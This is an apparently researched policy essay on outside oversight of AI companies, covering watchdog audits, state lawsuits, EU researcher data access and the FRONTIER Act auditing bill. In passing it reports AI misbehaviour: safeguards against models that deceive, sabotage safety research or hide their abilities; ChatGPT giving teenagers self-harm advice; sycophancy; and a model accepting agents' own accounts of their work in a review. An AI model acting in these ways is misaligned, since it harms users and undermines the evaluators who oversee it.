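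The city keeps no central register of the audits, and outsiders cannot easily compile one. Gutierrez and Metaxa (2025), of the ACLU and the University of Pennsylvania, had found 116 published audits by November 2024 but describe "extensive challenges" in locating and archiving them.

The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it refused to study why so few people complained, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

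The law changed some employers' behaviour. One told the Cornell team it had stopped using AI hiring tools for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that others avoided them "even in the absence of enforcement". Nobody knows whether applicants benefited, because the law doesn't require an audit of the human recruiters who replace the tools.

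The city now has more capacity to enforce the law. Shortly before becoming mayor in January 2026, Zohran Mamdani said laws were going unenforced for lack of funding and promised to double the DCWP's budget, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani appoints pro labor lawyer to run worker protection agency* (2025). By November the department had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, advises them to list their automated hiring tools before the department calls. Bigger employers may therefore start complying before they are fined, but only if they think a fine is likely.

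### The Midas Project's allegation in California

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them, which gives watchdogs more to check. In February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework. OpenAI disputes the claim (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

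OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had tried to clarify it in a safety report released with the model.

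The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model had already led the rankings for autonomous work. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on indirect ones and its own experts' judgement. OpenAI may still have been right about the model, but outsiders would need the internal test results to know, and SB 53 gives them no right to see those results.

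The dispute also shows a weakness in letting companies write the rules that bind them. Companies can more easily claim to have followed a vague rule than a precise one, so the law gives developers a reason to write vaguely. A ruling on what OpenAI's framework meant would reduce the advantage of vagueness, but the attorney general would have to bring a case first. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

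Prosecutors have good reason for this kind of silence, because it protects companies from publicity about baseless accusations. But it also means the Midas Project can't tell whether the state rejected its argument, is still considering it or never looked at it. Other developers don't learn whether they should read their own frameworks more strictly.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

Other state attorneys general have acted publicly. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under a state law against deceptive and unfair business practices. Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called it the first such lawsuit by a state. Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while knowing it was dangerous, particularly for children. It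 wants a court to stop the conduct and hold Altman personally liable.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) depends heavily on outside research. It cites a CCDH study in which researchers posed as teenagers. ChatGPT typically gave them a brief warning and then detailed advice on drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. The complaint also uses surveys by the child advocacy group Common Sense Media, the Washington Post's analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, a Mother Jones reporter's test of whether ChatGPT would help someone planning a shooting, and about a dozen academic studies.

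The complaint quotes CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, as saying there were "no guardrails". Uthmeier, a Republican, was therefore relying on the work of Ahmed's group while a Republican administration in Washington was trying to deport Ahmed. Officials can use good evidence even when their political allies dislike the people who produced it.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the complaint suggests. Several of the studies concern AI chatbots in general, so they can't show how often ChatGPT causes harm. The Washington Post analysed conversations that users had made public, which may differ from private ones. The complaint says that "every investigation" into teenagers' use of ChatGPT reaches the same result, but it cites only one, by CCDH. OpenAI's lawyers are likely to challenge the evidence on all of these points, and a court may reject research that was good enough for a news story.

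### What families and prosecutors can obtain

Florida also drew on lawsuits by people who had lost relatives. One concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Another comes from the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University. The alleged attacker had asked ChatGPT about guns and when the student union was busiest. Florida's complaint quotes both lawsuits by paragraph number.

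These lawsuits contain what the chatbot told a real user before a death. Testers can't produce that evidence, and nobody can dismiss it as the work of an adult pretending to be a child. Companies hold the full conversation logs, but a family may have the user's phone or account, and the police may obtain a suspect's. A few such conversations can't show how common the problem is, and OpenAI can dispute whether ChatGPT caused the deaths.

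A family can also sue without waiting for a regulator. If a judge allows the case to proceed, the family's lawyers can demand internal documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath, and a court can award compensation. Lawsuits work less well when the harm is spread across many people, as with biased hiring software, because each applicant's loss may be too small to interest a lawyer.

On 12 June a coalition of state attorneys general, 42 of them according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026), served OpenAI with a subpoena. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026), they want documents about advertising, efforts to keep users engaged, health data, children and older people, and "model sycophancy", a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Outsiders had measured sycophancy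 by reading ChatGPT's answers. The subpoenaed documents could show what OpenAI's staff knew about it and what they decided to do.

OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the states investigating it (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*). It had confidentially filed to go public days earlier, which probably gave it another reason to cooperate, since investors dislike unresolved investigations.

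These states could act without a new AI agency because their attorneys general already had lawyers, subpoena powers and general consumer protection laws. Watchdogs in the United States may therefore have more official support than the weakness of the federal testing centre suggests. However, consumer law fits a chatbot sold to the public much better than a model that a developer tests internally.

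### Evidence from other fields

It is hard to tell from individual cases whether exposure works, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without it. Researchers in other fields have found better comparisons.

*Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates* (2019), by Sarah Anderson, Mark Buntaine and colleagues, reports an experiment in China. The central government requires cities to publish information about how they manage pollution, but many fall short. A Chinese non-profit rates cities' compliance and publishes the results. The researchers randomly chose which of a group of previously unrated cities the non-profit would rate. After one year, the rated cities complied significantly better than the others, and the improvement lasted into the second year, when the non-profit rated them again.

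Public pressure doesn't seem to explain the effect of the non-profit's ratings, because the researchers found no increase in public or media attention to pollution. They think the ratings worked by making it easier for the central government to see which cities were disobeying it. City leaders in China depend on their superiors for promotion, so they had reason to care.

*When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (2022), by Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter, studied the effect of losing a watchdog. It compared facilities owned by listed American companies before and after a local newspaper closed, using facilities in other areas to account for general trends. After a closure, violations at local facilities rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15%. The researchers tested whether a declining local economy could explain both the closures and the violations, and concluded that it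 did not.

The rise in violations is small, but the study may understate it because the data cover only violations that government agencies caught and punished. If newspapers also tip off the agencies, a closure would leave more violations undetected and so missing from the data. The agencies operated both before and after the newspapers closed, so the study measures how much a newspaper adds to existing regulation, not how well it can replace a regulator.

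In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who uncovered 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees uncovered 17% of the cases, the media 13%, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main federal regulator of financial markets, only 7%. This seems to be strong evidence that insiders and outsiders without official authority can expose wrongdoing.

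But the three economists identified the frauds mainly through shareholder lawsuits, so the study provides little evidence about frauds that were exposed without legal consequences. The state also motivated some of the whistleblowers. Under a federal law, people who reveal fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, often 15% to 30%. Such claims are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in industries where these rewards were not available. Other differences between the industries may explain part of the gap, but the rewards depend on a court's power to make the company pay.

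A capable state therefore backed the watchdogs in all three studies, as it did in the Gujarat experiment. None of the studies tested exposure without such a state, so they can't show that it fails there. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii improved their software after the Gender Shades audit, although no regulator ordered them to. Embarrassment can be enough when a company can fix the fault cheaply and its customers care. It is less likely to be enough when the fix would delay an important model or end a profitable practice.

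### Do watchdogs delay the state?

New York's experience gives some support to the fear that governments will put off building regulators because watchdogs do the work for free. The DCWP said it lacked resources, and when it looked for violations, it used lists that outsiders had compiled. The reassuring audits that employers publish may be a bigger obstacle to building regulators, because a council member who read only those audits would see little reason to hire more inspectors.

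Yet exposure has also helped create regulators. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, published in February 1906, described filthy conditions in Chicago's meat-packing plants. President Theodore Roosevelt sent investigators, who confirmed much of the account. By the end of June, Congress had passed a meat inspection law that provided $3 million a year for federal inspectors. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, attacked the car industry. Less than a year later, Congress passed a law that led to federal safety standards for cars and an agency to enforce them.

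There are more recent examples in AI. In October 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, two months after Reuters published Meta's chatbot rules and Raine's parents sued OpenAI. Legislators had introduced the bill that January, partly because of an earlier lawsuit over a teenager's death, so the August events could at most have helped it pass. The EU's ban on AI tools that undress people took effect less than a year after the Grok scandal began. According to WilmerHale, New York's city council has banned personalised pricing with the DCWP's support. The ban came within a year of the Instacart price tests, though the department's new commissioner had his own interest in pricing.

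These examples don't show how often exposure leads to a law, because people remember the successes and forget the reports that nobody acted on. A new law also doesn't necessarily give the state more capacity. New York enacted its hiring law in 2021, but four years later the responsible department still said it lacked the resources for anything beyond a mainly complaint-driven system. SB 243 lets people sue companion chatbot operators for at least $1,000 per violation, which costs the state little but doesn't create an inspection agency. The meat inspection law, by contrast, came with money for inspectors.

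Budgets are therefore a better test than laws, and New York's record is mixed. The Cornell results had been public for almost two years when the Comptroller's review appeared, and the city had not hired a team to enforce the law in response. After the review, a council member proposed a city AI office that would take complaints and recommend enforcement, according to Hoodline. The DCWP's budget grew more because of Mamdani's election than because of either study. He wanted the whole department to do more, including for delivery workers.

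Whether watchdogs delay regulation probably depends on what they tell the public. The company programmes that Malhotra, Monin and Tomz studied probably weakened support for regulation by reassuring people, whereas Sinclair and Nader alarmed them. The risk of delay is therefore greatest with private auditors and invited evaluators. Even an honest finding that one product passed a test could persuade legislators that the whole industry is under control. An evaluator's report of problems should have the opposite effect.

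## Can governments lend their powers to outsiders?

The Midas Project could not see the test results that might have settled its dispute with OpenAI, and California would not say whether it was asking for them. A government can help with this problem by lending outsiders its legal powers. It could demand a company's records on a researcher's behalf, as the EU already does for research on large online platforms. It could also license private auditors whom the company has to let in, as some American legislators want to do for frontier developers.

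### How researchers get platform data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). The stronger one covers data the public can't see, such as what a recommendation algorithm showed different users, or the results of a company's experiments with new features. A request for this non-public data has five steps.

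1. The researcher applies through an EU website, names the data and explains how they would help to study a "systemic risk", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish the results free of charge.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base decides whether the project qualifies. It has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks.
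3. If the project qualifies, the regulator sends the platform a formal demand with a deadline.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on one of two grounds. Either it doesn't have the data, or access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request.
5. The regulator rules on the objection within 15 days, and the researcher then gets whatever access it has approved.

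A regulator, not the researcher, holds the power to compel information and uses it for one project at a time. This prevents open-ended searches through a platform's data, but it is slow. If the platform objects, almost five months can pass before the researcher sees anything, whereas AI Forensics published its first figures on Grok three days after collecting the data. The procedure therefore suits long studies better than emergencies. It also depends heavily on Ireland, a small country where Meta, Google, TikTok and X all have their European headquarters.

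The second way covers public data, such as posts and how many people viewed them. Researchers at non-profits can also use it, and they ask the platform directly without waiting for a regulator. But the platform therefore makes the first decision about who qualifies.

### Which AI systems the law reaches

Article 40 applies to online services, not to AI models. It covers the algorithms that rank posts, target advertisements and remove content on the largest platforms, as well as the images that Grok posts on X. It does not cover AI toys, hiring software, welfare algorithms or Grok's separate app, where AI Forensics found the worst material.

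Chatbots are a borderline case. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, far above the threshold, and the Commission began examining whether to treat it as a very large search engine. That designation would let researchers request data on, for example, how ChatGPT answers questions about elections, but it would not help them study a model that OpenAI was still testing internally.

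The AI Act has a separate arrangement for general-purpose models, which lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model using its power to demand access. A scientific panel of outside experts can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model and ask the Commission to demand information from the developer. This is a sensible way for a safety unit of about 40 people to borrow skills it lacks. However, the Commission chooses the experts and decides what they evaluate, so an academic with a well-founded suspicion can't use these powers without the Commission's help.

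### The fine on X and the researchers' lawsuits

The stronger form of access became available only on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, so most experience with the Act involves public data.

The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and took two years to fine it €120 million, the first fine under the Act. Obstructing researchers was one of three violations. X had banned eligible researchers from scraping and had put unnecessary obstacles in the way of those who applied for access. X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February 2026. The Commission also took the preliminary view in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data.

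Researchers can also sue a platform themselves. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit in Berlin, wanted X's public data to study the German election of February 2025. A Berlin court ordered X to provide the data about two weeks before the vote. X resisted, and in May the court lifted the order because it found that the case had not been urgent. A year after the first order, a higher Berlin court ordered X to give the group data for its research on Hungary's April 2026 election.

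The Hungarian case is encouraging because a small group enforced its right locally, without waiting for the Commission. But the German case shows how a company can win by delaying. Data about an election are most useful before people vote, and a fine two years later doesn't restore the chance to use them then.

### Two proposals for auditing AI

Article 40 helps outsiders do research, but nobody has to respond to what they find. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho look for a more complete approach by studying audits in finance, environmental protection and health. They distinguish auditors under contract to a company from outsiders, who have no such contract and can therefore represent the people the audited system affects. Outsiders are freer to criticise, but they usually lack access and legal protection.

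Raji and colleagues propose a national system for reporting AI incidents, so that outside auditors know where to look, and an oversight board to accredit them. Accredited auditors would get access to the systems they examine and protection from retaliation. Raji and colleagues conclude that audits alone are unlikely to hold anyone to account, so they also stress what happens afterward. The state would lend its power to compel information and keep the power to issue orders and penalties, while outsiders would detect harm and verify claims.

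This proposal could cover welfare offices and employers as well as frontier developers. That breadth is its main attraction, since most of the harms watchdogs have documented did not come from the most advanced models. It would also require the most work from the state, because a board that accredits auditors for housing, hiring and medicine needs to understand all three fields.

Brundage and colleagues focus on frontier developers and want auditors to have much deeper access. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its training processes, computing use and records of safety decisions. OpenAI excluded much of this from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The auditors could also widen an audit when new issues emerged, whereas METR was limited to seven questions. Their conclusions would lapse when the underlying facts changed, for example after a major model update.

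The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels because audits differ in how much they can prove. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. So an audit today can't give the public that assurance, even if the auditor is excellent and the company cooperates.

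The state would lend little legal force under this plan. It would approve the standards of a non-profit body that supervises auditors, and it could require audits of companies that sell to the government. Insurers might ask for audits too. But a developer that could do without public contracts and insurance could refuse an audit unless a law required one.

### The FRONTIER Act

By September 2026 the idea had spread well beyond academics. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers proposals from Congress, the states, the executive branch and industry. The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July.

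The bill would require AI companies to open their records to private auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license and supervise them. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out two levels of scrutiny:

- Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would need an annual independent audit of whether they follow their own safety framework.
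- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also have to retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time.

A developer that broke these rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, or about 7% of the revenue of a company just above the upper threshold. California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million for the whole violation.

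As part of the continuous assessment, the verifier would have to judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as low enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh that risk. No test can settle this, because people disagree about how much danger a useful product justifies. The bill would therefore lend verifiers some of the state's power to set standards as well as its power to compel information.

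It would leave the power to give orders with the government. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The power to suspend internal use matters because outsiders can't otherwise reach a model that a company has not released.

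But the July summary describes no such order for a verifier who finds a developer's precautions inadequate when the danger isn't imminent. The bill also defines catastrophic risk about as narrowly as SB 53 does, so a chatbot that gave dangerous advice to one teenager at a time would fall outside the definition.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties of the same kind on developers. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. But Jay Obernolte's office presents it as an advantage, and its *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* promises a single national standard instead of a patchwork.

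### What Trahan wants to change

Trahan's office released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November, with the full text still to come, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan (2026) describes some of the changes in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*. Evaluators would have a right to embedded access at the largest developers. Developers would have to report near misses as well as critical incidents, which would remove much of the doubt about cases like the Hugging Face break-in. If a developer failed to deal adequately with a catastrophic risk, the government could order specific corrections or pause the model.

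The power to order corrections addresses the biggest gap in the July bill. A verifier could report that a company's monitoring was poor, and an official could make the company improve it before anything terrible happened. A legal right to embedded access would also be firmer than the similar access that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised evaluators, since the companies can withdraw their promises.

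All of this was only a proposal in early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Trahan's party won majorities in both chambers in November, which improves the chances of a new version, but the president could veto it. The table shows who would do what under each arrangement.

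| Task | Article 40 | *Outsider Oversight* | *Frontier AI Auditing* | FRONTIER Act, July version | Trahan's November changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting harm | Researchers | Auditors, with a national incident system | Auditors | Verifiers and developers' incident reports | Adds reports of near misses |
| Compelling information | The regulator, on a researcher's behalf | Lent to accredited auditors | By contract, unless a law requires it | Lent to licensed verifiers | Adds a right to embedded access |
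| Verifying claims | Researchers | Auditors | Auditors | Auditors and verifiers | Evaluators embedded at the largest developers |
| Setting binding standards | State | State, with a board to accredit auditors | Non-profit body sets audit standards; government approves them | State sets minimum rules; verifiers judge acceptable risk | No change described |
| Ordering corrections | State | State | No new power | State, for imminent catastrophic risk | State, for inadequate precautions too |
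| Punishing or compensating | State fines | State | Auditors can lose accreditation | State fines | No change described |

### Trade secrets

A developer's training methods may be worth billions of dollars, and an auditor who has seen them could leak them or take a job with a competitor. Both the EU and the American bill respond by separating access to information from the right to publish it. Under Article 40, a platform that objects on trade-secret grounds must propose another way to give the researcher what they need. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would see everything and the public would get a redacted audit report.

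Brundage and colleagues add that a company could show its most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises, or let an AI system summarise it for the auditors. Such summaries may be unreliable. When METR relied on OpenAI's model to read transcripts, the model tended to accept the agents' own account of what they had done.

These precautions answer most of the objection to access, but the public must still trust whoever makes the redactions. OpenAI kept most of METR's excerpts out of the published report, and nobody with authority over OpenAI could check whether they were sensitive. An official with the full report could check whether redactions were justified. It is unclear from the July summary whether the Under Secretary would receive the full audit report or only the redacted one, and Congress should specify which in the text.

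### Who would do the audits?

Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow rapidly without loss of quality, which is difficult when so few organisations can test frontier models well. Auditors also lack some of the methods they need. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an earlier blueprint for a federal framework for relying on third-party audits whose methods "do not yet exist".

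The FRONTIER Act would ease the shortage by letting verifiers subcontract specialised work. Congress could also start with the very large developers, probably a handful of companies, and add the others as the auditing field grew. If it required more audits than competent people can carry out, the reports could be as unreliable as Gujarat's.

Supporters of the July bill hope that demand for verification will create a supply of verifiers. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill as the start of a "competitive marketplace". Competition can lead to better and cheaper tests when the buyer wants the truth. But under the July version, the developer would be the buyer, and a verifier could win business by being lenient. *Outsider Oversight* defines outsiders in a way that excludes such a verifier.

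The bill partly protects against this. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, licences would come with conflict-of-interest rules, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. The Digital Services Act already has similar rules for a different kind of audit. Very large platforms must pay for an independent audit each year, and an auditor can't charge a fee that depends on the result or serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Gujarat's old scheme had a stricter time limit, but this didn't keep its auditors honest.

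Industry support for the July bill is therefore unsurprising. OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. So does AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing institute, whose policy director praised its "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Neither organization would lose much from a market in which developers hire their own verifiers, though their support doesn't make the bill bad.

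Congress could instead let the government assign evaluators to developers. Developers would no longer choose their own, but an administration could send a lenient evaluator to a friendly company and a hostile one to a company it disliked. This risk is plausible, since a judge found that the FTC's investigation of Media Matters looked like retaliation. Choosing at random from all licensed evaluators with the right skills would protect the public from the companies without exposing the companies to government retaliation. Gujarat now leaves the choice to software for much the same reason.

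### Who would supervise the auditors?

Lending powers to outsiders saves the state from doing every inspection, but someone still has to decide who gets a licence, spot poor inspections and act on good ones. In New York City, where this oversight was weak, officials missed most of the potential violations that the State Comptroller's staff found at the same companies.

The FRONTIER Act would give this job to the Under Secretary, who would also write the minimum rules for safety frameworks and receive incident reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July bill establishes the position in a single line of its definitions. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to complete three sets of rules. By comparison, the Digital Services Act became law in November 2022, and its detailed rules for researchers' access took effect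 almost three years later, even though the Commission already had thousands of staff and long experience of regulating companies.

Trahan accepts that oversight depends on the people and tools behind it. An office that licensed auditors and repeated a sample of their tests could be much smaller than one that did every audit itself. But its staff would have to be skilled enough to do the audits themselves, and AI companies compete hardest for those people.
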